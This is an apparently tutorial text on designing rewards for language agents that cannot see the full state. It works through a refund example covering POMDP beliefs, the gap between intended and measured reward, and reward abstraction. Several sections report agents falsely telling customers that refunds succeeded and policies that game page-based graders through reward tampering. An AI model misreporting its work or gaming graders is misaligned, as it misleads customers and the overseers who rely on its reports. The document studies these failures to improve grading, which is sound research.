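# Specifying Rewards for Language Agents That Cannot See the Whole State

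## Background: what the agent sees, what the grader sees, and what is true

A language agent is a system built on a language model that acts over many steps by writing text, calling software tools or operating a screen. To train or test one, someone has to give each episode of work a numerical score, called the reward, which is high if the work went well and low if it went badly. Scoring causes little trouble in chess, because both players and the referee can see the whole board. But an agent that works on a company's database sees only what its tools return, which may differ from what the database holds. The grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, usually has a partial view too, often different from the agent's.

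Suppose an agent has to refund a customer for a returned order. It looks up the order, calls the payment tool and gets back a confirmation page. The customer cares whether the refund was recorded in the payment system's ledger, but the agent reads only the page. How much credit the agent deserves when the page shows "success" depends on how closely the page tracks the ledger, and there is standard mathematics for this.

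### Acting on a hidden state

The simplest model of a task that unfolds in steps is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change states, and a reward. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. *On the Relationship Between Structure in Natural Language and Models* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Patel and Konidaris, 2020) describes this as the special case in which the agent perceives everything it needs for its decision at every step. In the general case, the agent never has direct access to the state, and the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the techniques for solving such problems from operations research into artificial intelligence.

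A POMDP has seven parts, (S, A, T, O, Z, R, γ). In the refund task they look like this:

- S is the set of states. A state holds everything that matters for what happens next and for the reward: the order, the ledger, the customer's private wishes.
- A is the set of actions, such as a tool call with its arguments, a message to the customer, or the decision to stop.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′. Calling the refund tool might add the refund to the ledger with probability 0.8 and leave the ledger unchanged otherwise.
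- O is the set of observations: web pages, error messages, the customer's replies.
- Z(o | s′, a) is the observation function, the probability that the agent receives observation o after action a has led to state s′. The habits of the confirmation page belong here.
- R(s, a) is the reward, say +1 if the episode ends with the refund in the ledger and −1 if it ends without. (Whether a reward should depend on states, on observations or on whole histories is a question of its own.)
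- γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. Where a single verdict at the end is all that counts, γ can simply be 1.

The model also needs a starting belief, b₀, which gives the probability of each state before the agent has done anything. The history at step t is the agent's observations and actions so far, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, oₜ). A trajectory is the full record of an episode, including the states that nobody observed. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, can use only the history.

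Customer-service benchmarks fit this form closely. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes τ-bench, which tests an agent serving a simulated customer. The hidden state consists of a snapshot of the database and the customer's private context. Tool calls change the database deterministically, but a language model generates the customer's replies, so that part of the transition function is random. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, use a similar split for 507 business workflows, including refunds. Their simulated customer opens with a fixed request and reveals further facts, which are part of the hidden state, only if the agent asks.

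The database half can be just as hard to observe. In the enterprise setting of *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), a tool's response may omit changes that the agent's action caused, including knock-on changes in other records. Whether an action obeys company policy in this setting also depends on the hidden state, so an agent can break a rule without seeing any sign of it.

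### The language decision process

*Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of software environments for training agents on scientific work such as DNA cloning and literature search. It defines a language decision process as a POMDP whose actions and observations are strings. The definition adds an alphabet V (in this case the Unicode characters) to the tuple and makes both A and O subsets of V*, the set of all finite strings over V. The states need not be text. If the agent runs code, the state includes the file system, package versions, environment variables and hardware, while the observation is only the output message.

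In this scheme, only contact with the outside world counts as an action. Reasoning and memory retrieval are part of the policy, so a thought can affect the reward only through what the agent then does. *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) also attaches reward only to complete actions. It shows that if each token, the word or word fragment that a model emits at a time, counts as a separate step with a discount below 1, the values estimated in training differ from those of the original task. The difference grows with the length of the action and disappears when the discount within an action is exactly 1.

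Aviary's observation function Z is deterministic, meaning each state produces exactly one observation. Many states can still produce the same observation. For example, a command may print "done" for many different file systems. Two situations are aliased when they deserve different rewards but look the same to the agent or to the grader, and determinism does not prevent this. A deterministic Z can also describe an erratic confirmation page, if the state includes whatever determines what the page shows, such as whether an internal request timed out. The randomness then moves from Z to the agent's uncertainty about the state.

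The latest observation is rarely enough to act on. For example, a "success" page is little use to an agent that no longer knows which order it submitted. Narayanan and colleagues therefore let the agent keep its own state, which is typically the history of its previous observations and actions.

An agent can appear faulty because of what an experiment lets it observe. Abrich (2026) corrects such a mistake in *Screenshots Are Not State*, a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces. Abrich had first reported that after a crash in the middle of a batch, agents entered a record twice in 10 of 16 episodes with one model and 11 of 16 with another. Those agents had received only the form controls and links, without the page text or any memory of what they had seen, so they often could not see the record they had already saved. When Abrich reran the experiment with page text and memory, none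 of 32 episodes produced a duplicate, and Abrich withdrew the claim.

### Updating a belief

Since the state is hidden, the best an agent can have is a belief: a probability distribution over states, given the history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one b′. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, write the update in the standard form, which in the present notation is

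b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, before the new observation is taken into account. The factor Z then reweights each possible state by how well it accounts for the observation. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1.

For the refund, the prediction step gives 0.8 that the payment system recorded it. Suppose the page shows "success" with probability 0.95 if the refund is in the ledger, and with probability 0.5 if it is not. Multiplying out gives four cases:

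| | Page shows "success" | Page shows something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund in the ledger | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Refund not in the ledger | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

An agent that reads "success" is in one of the cases in the first column. Its belief that the refund exists rises from 0.8 to 0.76/0.86, or about 0.88. With a reward of +1 for a recorded refund and −1 otherwise, its expected reward is 0.76/0.86 − 0.10/0.86, or about 0.77. If the page shows anything else, the belief drops to 0.04/0.14, or about 0.29, and the expected reward to about −0.43. Weighted by how often each page appears, the two expected rewards average to exactly 0.6, the same as before the agent looked, because reading the page doesn't change whether the refund exists.

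The belief rises only from 0.8 to 0.88 because the page is weak evidence. It is only 1.9 times as likely to show "success" when a refund is recorded as when none is. Reloading the page may not help. If the same cached page comes back, the agent has learned nothing new, and multiplying the odds by 1.9 again would wrongly raise its belief to 0.94. If the page showed "success" equally often in both cases, the belief would stay at 0.8. Abrich proves a general version of this last point for screenshots. When the deciding fact is off the screen, in an unopened tab or a record that no view lists, and the visible state is already known, a single screenshot gives no information about whether the task succeeded.

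The agent is not given the numbers 0.8, 0.95 and 0.5. Six and colleagues built a system that tries to learn such quantities. A language model writes the transition and observation functions as code, starting from ten recorded trajectories, and revises the code based on how well the resulting beliefs explain what the agent observed. The system matched a rival method that had access to the hidden states during learning. However, the tests were grid worlds, Minesweeper and stacked blocks, and the experimenters supplied the layout of the state. Most deployed agents do not explicitly update a belief, but the belief is still useful to the reward designer as a measure of what the agent's history supports.

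### Why the page and the ledger disagree

The 50 per cent chance of a false "success" is an invented figure, but the mechanism behind it is ordinary. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calls a tool atomic if its response accurately reports the change it made, and lists the ways in which real tools fall short. A compound operation may go through only in part and still return a success code, so that the refund request exists but the ledger entry does not. A request may also time out after the server has entered the refund in the ledger, in which case the agent gets an error and a naive retry pays the customer twice. Many databases also take a while to copy an update to all their servers, so a check made right after the refund may read an out-of-date copy. Reading the ledger is therefore also an observation, with its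 own Z.

Agents also report successes that never happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 public runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In one, an airline agent told the customer that a $686 refund had gone through, but the database had no record of it. False claims of success like this ended 45 per cent of failed runs in the airline tasks and 47 per cent in retail. The share was 3 per cent in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the state independently. Advani classified the closing messages by matching phrases, and human readers agreed with the classification in 91.5 per cent of a sample of 200. Advani acknowledges that a single telecom domain is weak evidence that the independent check made the difference. The airline and retail figures are still enough to show that the agent's own account can't substitute for checking the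 state.

### Intended and measured reward

It is easy to confuse what the agent observes, what the grader observes, and what the designer knows or would want to know. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates them in 120 simulated customer-service tasks from regulated industries. The agent receives the customer's messages, its policy instructions and the results of its tool calls. A program that checks the outcome receives the customer's goal, the reference facts and the final business records. A set of fixed rules and a language-model judge examine the record of the interaction. The simulated customer has the private facts but never sees the tool calls.

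The intended reward is the score the designer would give with full knowledge of what happened. The measured reward is the score the grader computes, and training and evaluation use only this score. Let τ now stand for a trajectory and g(τ) for the part of it that reaches the grader. The intended reward is R\*(τ) and the measured reward is M(g(τ)). If two trajectories give the grader the same evidence, they get the same measured reward, however much their intended rewards differ. Separating them requires a change to g, because any refinement of M would still receive the same input for both.

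A grader that reads the confirmation page might give +1 for "success" and −1 for anything else. Over many episodes, the average measured reward is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72, while the average intended reward is 0.60. In 10 episodes out of 100, the grader rewards a refund that does not exist (a false positive), and in 4 it rejects one that does (a false negative). These errors partly cancel in the average, so the gap is only 0.12 even though the grader scores 14 per cent of episodes wrongly.

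A grader that could see the ledger would avoid these mistakes, but even a full view of the final records may not be enough to assign the intended reward. Yu and colleagues describe two agents that file the same bank dispute. One tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it, as a US banking rule, Regulation E, requires in that case. The other leaves this out, but both produce identical records. Across 840 runs by seven models, 69.3 per cent passed the outcome check and only 13.8 per cent passed both the outcome and the process checks. A designer who wants the disclosures made but rewards only the final records would give full reward to more than half of all runs despite a skipped or botched required step. The judge that performs the process check is also fallible. On 120 runs that were also used to develop the judge, it agreed with a human expert 88 per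 cent of the time, and the expert had failed about three in ten of the runs that the judge passed.

In a simulation, the designer writes both the database and the customer's wishes, so they could in principle work out the intended reward for any trajectory. With a real payment system and a real customer, nobody has the full trajectory. The intended reward is still a meaningful standard, but nobody can compute it directly, so any estimate of the gap has to come from better evidence on a sample of cases.

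The gap can arise at several points. A designer may base the reward on the wrong input, such as what the page shows instead of what the ledger records. A simplified description of the state may omit a detail that matters, such as which of two cards received the money. The software that marks whether a refund was recorded may be wrong. A human reviewer, or a reward model trained on reviewers' judgments, may judge from the transcript without checking the ledger. Or the customer may have wanted a replacement but never said so.

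## What the reward should be a function of: states, observations or histories

A designer could compute the refund reward from the ledger, from the page on the agent's screen, or from everything the agent saw and did during the episode. This choice determines g, the part of the trajectory that the grader receives. In the table, "stop" is the action that ends the episode.

| Input | Example in the refund task | Differences it can reflect | Who can compute it |
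|---|---|---|---|
| State, R(s, a) | R(s, stop) = +1 if the ledger holds the refund, −1 if not | Anything in the current state, but not the route that led there | Someone who can read the ledger, such as the operator of a simulator |
| Observation, R(o, a) | R(o, stop) = +1 if the latest page shows "success", −1 if not | Only what the latest observation shows | Anyone who can see the page, including the agent |
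| History, R(h, a) | R(h, stop) = +1 if "success" appears after an identity check, −1 if not | Any difference in what the agent saw and did, including the order | Anyone who keeps the full log |

*τ-bench* (2024) uses mainly a state reward, since its grader can read the hidden database. The reward is 1 if the final database is identical to the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. The second condition depends on the conversation, so the reward is also slightly dependent on history. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that scoring the final state accepts many routes to the same result but does not measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction.

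### Training on a state the agent never sees

An agent can learn from a ledger it cannot read, because a state reward has an exact counterpart that depends only on the history. Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, define this history reward as

R(h, a) = E[R(s, a) | h] = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a),

where b is the belief after history h. For the refund, the formula gives the expected rewards from the previous section: about 0.77 for stopping after a "success" page and −0.43 for stopping after any other page.

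Both rewards give every policy the same expected total. The agent chooses its action from the history alone, so the action carries no information about the state beyond what the history contains. Averaging R(s, a) over the states that are possible after h therefore gives R(h, a), whichever policy produced h. Averaging over histories as well, and adding up the steps, gives

E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(hₜ, aₜ)].

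The two rewards therefore have the same best policies. A designer with a simulator can give the ledger reward of +1 or −1 without computing a belief. Individual rewards are noisier than their average of 0.77 or −0.43, but training averages over many episodes.

The argument applies to the reward, but not to every other use of the hidden state in training. Many methods also train a critic, a second model that predicts how much reward is still to come. Because the critic is not needed after training, some designers give it the simulator's state instead of the history. Baisero and Amato prove that the value such a critic should predict is generally not well defined. Suppose the database is the same in two episodes, but the agent has looked up the order number in only one of them. The expected future reward differs between the episodes, but a critic given only the database cannot distinguish them.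 A critic given both the history and the state does not have this problem.

### A reward the agent can see is an observation

The equality above also assumes that the agent does not see the reward while it is still working. The tutorial *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) notes that reinforcement learning research sometimes lets the agent act on past rewards, which implicitly makes them part of its observations. If the reward depends on hidden facts, seeing it tells the agent something about those facts.

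Suppose the training software shows the agent a score after each tool call, +1 if the ledger contains the refund and −1 if it does not. The last score becomes the episode's reward. Each attempt to record the refund succeeds with probability 0.8, and the payment tool ignores duplicates, so the agent can safely retry. An agent that retries once whenever the score is −1 gets the refund recorded with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, for an average reward of 0.92.

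A deployed agent has no such display. If it can retry once, its best policy is to retry when the page doesn't show "success". Only half of the missing refunds produce a page without "success", so the refund is in the ledger with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and the average reward is 0.76. An agent that has learned to watch the score and ignore the page never retries without the score, so its average reward falls from 0.92 to 0.60.

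To keep the reward from revealing hidden state to the agent, the designer can send it to the training algorithm and keep it out of the agent's context until the episode ends. If the deployed agent will also be shown the reward, the designer can instead treat the reward display as part of the observation function Z. A reward computed from the agent's own history by a rule the agent knows reveals nothing more about the state, because the agent already has all of its inputs.

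Partial scores can also leak hidden information. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tests voice agents on a utility company's billing line. When a caller fails the identity check, the tool returns the number of attempts left but not which detail was wrong. Rewarding the agent during the call for each correct detail would reveal which one was wrong.

### Why a reward for the page can favour the worse policy

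Checking the ledger can be slow or impossible, while the page is always available. Two policies illustrate what can go wrong with rewarding the page. Policy A checks the order details and then calls the ordinary refund tool, which records 90 per cent of refunds in the ledger. The page behaves as before, so it shows "success" with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 90.5 per cent. Policy B sends each refund to a batch queue, whose page always shows "success", but only 60 per cent of the queued refunds reach the ledger.

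| | Refund recorded | Page shows "success" | Average reward for the record | Average reward for the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 90.5% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Policy B | 60% | 100% | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Rewarding the record will produce policy A, and rewarding the page will produce policy B. If training moves the agent from A to B, the measured reward rises from 0.81 to 1.00, but a third of the refunds that used to be recorded no longer are.

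Policy B wins because its choice of tool changes how the page relates to the ledger. An unreliable page alone would not cause this reversal. If every policy faced the ordinary page, then for a policy that got a share q of refunds recorded, the page would show "success" with probability 0.5 + 0.45q, and the average page reward would be 0.9q. That reward rises with q, so the page and the ledger would rank all policies in the same order.

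*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats this as tampering with the input of the reward function. The agent tampers if it moves the relationship between the observation and the relevant facts outside the range the designer intended. In the paper's example, an agent in a grid world should collect diamonds, but can earn more reward by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. An agent that needs the camera to find its way has some reason to keep the lens clear. The incentive to tamper is stronger if the grader uses a separate camera, because the agent can cover that camera and still see. A language agent has this stronger incentive when its grader reads only a status report that the agent wrote, since a false report does not deprive the agent of any information.

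Calibrating the page reward better does not solve the problem. Under policy A, 94.5 per cent of "success" pages come with a recorded refund, so such a page is worth 0.89 on average, and any other page is worth −0.05. If the designer uses these values as the reward, A averages 0.80, which is correct. But B gets a "success" page every time, so it averages 0.89 and still beats A, even though the page is worth only 0.20 when B produces it. The tutorial on agent-state policies proves a related result for Q-learning, a standard training method. It shows that if the agent learns from a summary of the history that omits something relevant, the resulting values depend on which policy collected the data.

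Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) point out in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* that rewards learned from human comparisons have the same limit if the reward model receives only the latest observation.

A history reward can separate the two policies because the log records which tool the agent called. It can assign 0.20 to "success" from the queue, and 0.89 or −0.05 to the ordinary tool's pages. A then averages 0.80 and B averages 0.20, the same as if the grader read the ledger every time. But someone must first compare enough queued refunds with the ledger to find the 60 per cent figure.

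*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* also proves that a history reward without this weakness exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The construction pays the agent only as long as it follows that policy. As the paper concedes, a designer who already knew such a policy could simply program it. (Rewarding the agent's belief cannot achieve more, since a belief contains no information that is missing from the history.)

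### What a reward on the current state can express

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current step, with no memory of earlier ones. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, investigated which tasks such a reward can capture. They considered three ways to say what an agent should do:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should score higher than every other policy;
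- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs uncompared;
- a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length, which may also leave some pairs uncompared.

For each of these, they proved that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. One example is a grid world in which the agent may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one.

In a small refund task, an agent fills in two forms, each for half of the refund, and chooses "card" or "voucher" on each. The customer wants one of each, in either order. The state contains only the form that is currently open. Let x be the reward for a choice on the first form and y the reward for a choice on the second, including any discount. The two acceptable policies earn x(card) + y(voucher) and x(voucher) + y(card). The two unacceptable ones earn x(card) + y(card) and x(voucher) + y(voucher). Each pair has the same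 total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones. If the state also contained the first choice, the reward would be easy to write.

Abel and colleagues found tasks with no suitable Markov reward in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and the share of sets without a Markov reward grew as the acceptable policies became more varied. For any finite environment, their algorithm finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, in polynomial time. But it needs the full list of states and transition probabilities, which nobody has for a company's live systems. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them, which matters to a designer who wants to use the same grading code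 for many companies.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approached the question from the other side. The reward hypothesis is the idea that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. They asked what must be true of a person's preferences for this to hold. The preferences are over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over finite histories, and there are five conditions:

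1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
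5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two lotteries multiplies the difference in value between them by a number from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step.

The first four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that every history h can be assigned a utility u(h) so that the better lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. This is enough to define a reward on histories. When a new step t, consisting of an observation and an action, follows a history h, the designer can set the reward to the increase in utility, r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is h followed by t. The rewards over an episode then add up to the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. Computing them may require a complete memory of the episode.

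The fifth condition removes the need for memory. In terms of utility, it requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

for any first step t and any lotteries A and B. A shared first step can shrink the difference between two continuations, but it cannot reverse their order. Bowling and colleagues proved that all five conditions hold if and only if there is a reward r(t) on the latest step alone which, together with the discount γ(t), reproduces the preferences. They also wrote the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The card-and-voucher task breaks the fifth condition, because the first choice determines which second choice is better.

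The two results make different assumptions about observability. Abel and colleagues assume that the environment is finite and that both the policy and the reward depend on the full state. Bowling and colleagues do not need a state. In the basic version of their theorem, the preferences concern the agent's observations and actions. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), a later review, says that whatever the agent wants must then come down to steering its observable experience. "The refund is in the ledger" is such a goal only if some observation shows the ledger. In a second version, the preferences concern the designer's observations, which can include the ledger even if the agent's do not.

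"Markov" therefore means different things in the two papers. Abel and colleagues use it for a reward that depends on the current state, while Bowling and colleagues use it for one that depends on the latest observation and action. Bowling and colleagues' theorem justifies rewarding the confirmation page only for a designer who cares about nothing but pages. Neither version covers a preference about the ledger if nobody can observe it.

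Some ordinary business goals violate the axioms whatever the reward takes as input. Bowling and colleagues show this for goals that cap the average of some unwanted quantity. For example, a company might want to complete as many refunds as possible while paying at most 1 per cent wrongly. A careful policy completes 70 per cent and pays none wrongly. A hasty policy completes 95 per cent but pays 2 per cent wrongly, so the company prefers the careful one. If each policy is mixed half and half with a slow one that completes 60 per cent without mistakes, the careful mixture completes 65 per cent. The hasty mixture completes 77.5 per cent and pays exactly 1 per cent wrongly, so the company now prefers the hasty mixture. This reversal violates the independence axiom, and no reward that is summed and averaged can reproduce it. The company can instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each wrongful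 refund, or enforce the cap outside the reward.

### When the order of events matters

Many companies require an agent to verify a customer's identity before paying a refund. An agent that pays first and verifies afterwards can leave the same ledger as one that verifies first, so a reward based on the final ledger gives both the same score. The rule also breaks the fifth axiom, because the earlier step reverses which of two continuations is better. Paying the refund is better than declining it after a successful identity check, but worse without a check.

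One remedy is a history reward R(h, refund) that is +1 if h contains a successful identity check and −1 otherwise. The other is to add a memory bit m to the state, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 when a check succeeds. The reward R((s, m), refund) = 2m − 1 has the same values and is Markov again. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that a finite automaton can serve as the memory for longer rules. Abel and colleagues doubt that general history rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length. The enlarged state avoids that difficulty when one bit of memory is enough.

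The memory should change when the verification tool reports a match, not when the agent writes that it has verified the customer. The policy text in *τ-Knowledge* (2026), another customer-service benchmark, requires the customer to correctly give two out of date of birth, email, phone number and address, and the agent must then log the verification in a separate database record. If such a record has no time stamp, an agent that issues the refund before verifying the customer ends up with the same final database as one that verifies first. The grader must either compare the times of the verification and the refund or read the record at the moment of the refund.

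*VAmoS Bench* (2026) scores the history of an agent that replaces bank cards, checking whether verification came before any action. In its successor, *VAmoS Part Deux*, the software enforces this order because the account tools do not work until verification succeeds. Enforcement is safer where possible, because it prevents the forbidden sequence from occurring. But the successor's agent must also quote a payment arrangement before creating it, and a grader needs the conversation to check whether it did.

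Ignoring how an agent reached its result can change which agent looks best. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-scored runs of three models on τ-bench, counting a success only if it also passed six checks, such as whether the agent's actions followed company policy and whether its statements matched the data it had retrieved. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27 to 78 per cent of the original successes failed at least one check. In the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 fell from 68 to 16 per cent and Kimi-K2-Thinking from 61 to 27 per cent, which reversed their ranking.

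A language model judged these checks using the company policy, the reference solution and the full transcript. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and agreed with about 94 per cent of the rejections. Their review did not measure how many violations the judge had missed. The score also treats every violation as equally serious, so one misstated rule cancels a success just as an unauthorised payment does.

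Loosely worded history checks can also penalise good behaviour. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the instructions for checking τ-bench runs count a cancellation as a violation only if the agent carries it out and the customer neither requested nor confirmed it. They explicitly specify that refusing to cancel does not violate this rule.

### Choosing the input

To choose an input, a designer can list the facts that would change the intended reward and find out where evidence of each one appears. If a fact is in the final state and someone can read it, a state reward is best. If the reward depends on the order of events or on how the agent acts during the episode, the designer should add a small memory to the state, or use a history reward if the relevant past is too varied for that. If nobody can read the state in every episode, a history reward can take its values from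 a sample of episodes that someone has checked. The designer has to renew that sample as the agent changes, because a new policy may use tools that the old sample barely covers. A reward based on the latest observation works only if earlier events don't matter and the agent cannot change how the observation relates to the facts.

Several signs point to a wrong choice:

- The measured reward rises during training, but the share of refunds found in spot checks of the ledger does not.
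- The agent sees "success" more often than the page should allow. With the ordinary page, even an agent that got every refund recorded would see it only 95 per cent of the time, so policy B's 100 per cent is suspicious before anyone opens the ledger.
- Swapping the identity check and the refund in a log leaves the score unchanged.
- Performance drops when the designer hides the reward from the agent during the episode.
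- The grader rejects outcomes that the customer would accept. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks in which the database comparison penalised any change to the records, although a more detailed check correctly accepted the agent's alternative solution. In such cases the reward depends on details of the state that it should ignore.

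## Which details can be left out: abstraction that preserves the reward

An abstraction is a mapping that treats many states or histories as one. A designer whose grader compares whole databases has chosen an abstraction that keeps irrelevant details, so the grader may reject a correct refund because the agent worded a comment field differently. If the grader only checks that the ledger contains a refund, the abstraction leaves out which card was paid, and the grader may accept a payment to the wrong one.

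Agents need abstractions too, because long histories are expensive to process and eventually exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. A refund task therefore involves two separate mappings:

- The designer's abstraction maps states to the facts that the reward mentions, such as the amount paid and the card that received it.
- The agent's abstraction maps histories to what the agent remembers.

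If the designer's abstraction omits the card, the agent earns the same reward for using the right card or the wrong one, so training doesn't teach it to choose correctly. Improving the agent's memory won't fix this. If only the agent's memory omits the card, the reward still drops when the agent uses the wrong one, but the agent needs a better memory to tell which one to use.

### Five conditions for merging states

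The classical theory assumes that the agent can see the state. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, list five conditions under which a designer might merge two states. Several of them use the optimal action value Q\*(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. In the table, planning means computing a policy from the merged model, and Q-learning means estimating action values from experience.

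| Merged states must share | Does planning find the best policy? | Does Q-learning find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The optimal value of every action | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the values themselves may never settle |
| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

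Two states s₁ and s₂ share rewards and transitions if, for every action a, R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and both states have the same probability of leading to each merged state. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the conditions run from finest to coarsest. States that satisfy the condition in one row also satisfy those in every row below it, so the lower rows permit more merging.

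Suppose a submitted refund can be "pending" or "paid", and the reward for stopping is +1 if the money eventually arrives and −1 if it never does. Whether a designer can merge the two statuses depends on how the payment system works.

If every pending refund arrives and all tools treat the two statuses alike, the statuses have the same rewards and transitions, so merging them is harmless. If the agent has a cancel tool that works only on pending refunds, the value of cancelling differs between the two statuses. Planning on the merged states is still safe, because stopping remains a best action in both, with a value of +1.

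Now suppose that only 80 per cent of pending refunds arrive and the agent cannot affect whether they do. Stopping is still the best action in both states, but it is worth 1 for a paid refund and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for a pending one. Because these values differ, merging the states can make an earlier decision worse. Suppose the agent can choose an instant transfer, which costs 0.1 and always leads to "paid", or a free standard transfer, which leads to "pending". The instant transfer is better, at 0.9 against 0.6. But in the merged model both transfers lead to the same state, with some value v. The instant transfer then appears to be worth v − 0.1 and the standard one v, so the agent picks the standard transfer and earns 0.6.

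More data does not correct this error, because no value of v reverses the comparison. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still work in such cases. It compares whole policies by the reward they earn, so it could find the higher-earning policy, which chooses the instant transfer.

If the agent can instead chase a refund, which ensures that a pending one arrives but lowers the reward by 0.1, the best action also depends on whether the refund is pending or paid. Chasing a pending refund yields 0.9, against 0.6 for stopping, but chasing a paid one loses 0.1 for no benefit. If half of all refunds are pending, an agent that can tell them apart averages 0.95, while one that can't averages at most 0.90, by always chasing.

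All of this assumes that the reward distinguishes the two statuses. If the designer's abstraction merges them and the grader gives +1 for either, the standard transfer gets a measured reward of 1.0 and the instant transfer gets 0.9. An agent with perfect memory will then learn to use the standard transfer and stop at "pending" without ever chasing it, which yields an average intended reward of 0.6.

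### What a summary of the history must predict

An agent that cannot see the state has to summarise its history instead. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, work out when a summary σ(h) of the history h is good enough. They call it an information state if it meets two conditions for every history and action:

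1. It predicts the expected reward: E[R | h, a] = E[R | σ(h), a].
2. It predicts its own next value: P(σ(h′) | h, a) = P(σ(h′) | σ(h), a), where h′ is the history one step later.

If both conditions hold, planning with the summary gives the same values as planning with the full history. The full history always meets them, and so does the belief in a POMDP, but a much smaller summary can be enough. In one example from Subramanian and colleagues, a machine wears out unseen between inspections. The agent needs to remember only the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then.

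A summary can easily satisfy the first condition but not the second. Suppose it contains only the probability that the refund is in the ledger. After a page without "success", this probability is 0.29, and stopping is worth about −0.43. But if the payment tool allows one retry, predicting the next step also requires the summary to record whether the agent has used it. If the retry is still available, the probability can rise at the next step; otherwise, the tool returns an error.

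The summary does not have to predict everything on the screen. Subramanian and colleagues consider a state with two parts that evolve independently and a reward that depends on only one. The agent can forget the other part, even if it fills most of the next observation, as an advertisement on a web page might.

### How much an imperfect summary can cost

Summaries of real conversations will rarely meet these conditions exactly. In the approximate version, the predicted reward may be off by up to ε and the predicted distribution of the next summary by up to δ. Subramanian and colleagues prove that a policy planned on the summary then loses at most

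2(ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ)

compared with the best policy that uses the full history. The factor ρ converts errors in the predicted summary into errors in value. If δ is the total variation distance, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, then ρ is the gap between the highest and lowest predicted values. (Subramanian and colleagues define the distance as twice this and halve ρ, so the product is the same.)

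To see where the bound comes from, let α be the largest error in any predicted action value. The error has three sources:

- The immediate reward is off by at most ε.
- The probabilities of the next summaries are off, which changes the expected future value by at most γρδ.
- The values of those next summaries are themselves off by at most α, which the discount reduces to γα.

So α ≤ ε + γρδ + γα, which gives α ≤ (ε + γρδ)/(1 − γ). The loss can be as large as 2α, because the estimated value may be α too low for the best policy and α too high for the chosen one. The full proof works backwards from the last step of a finite task and then lets the number of steps grow without limit.

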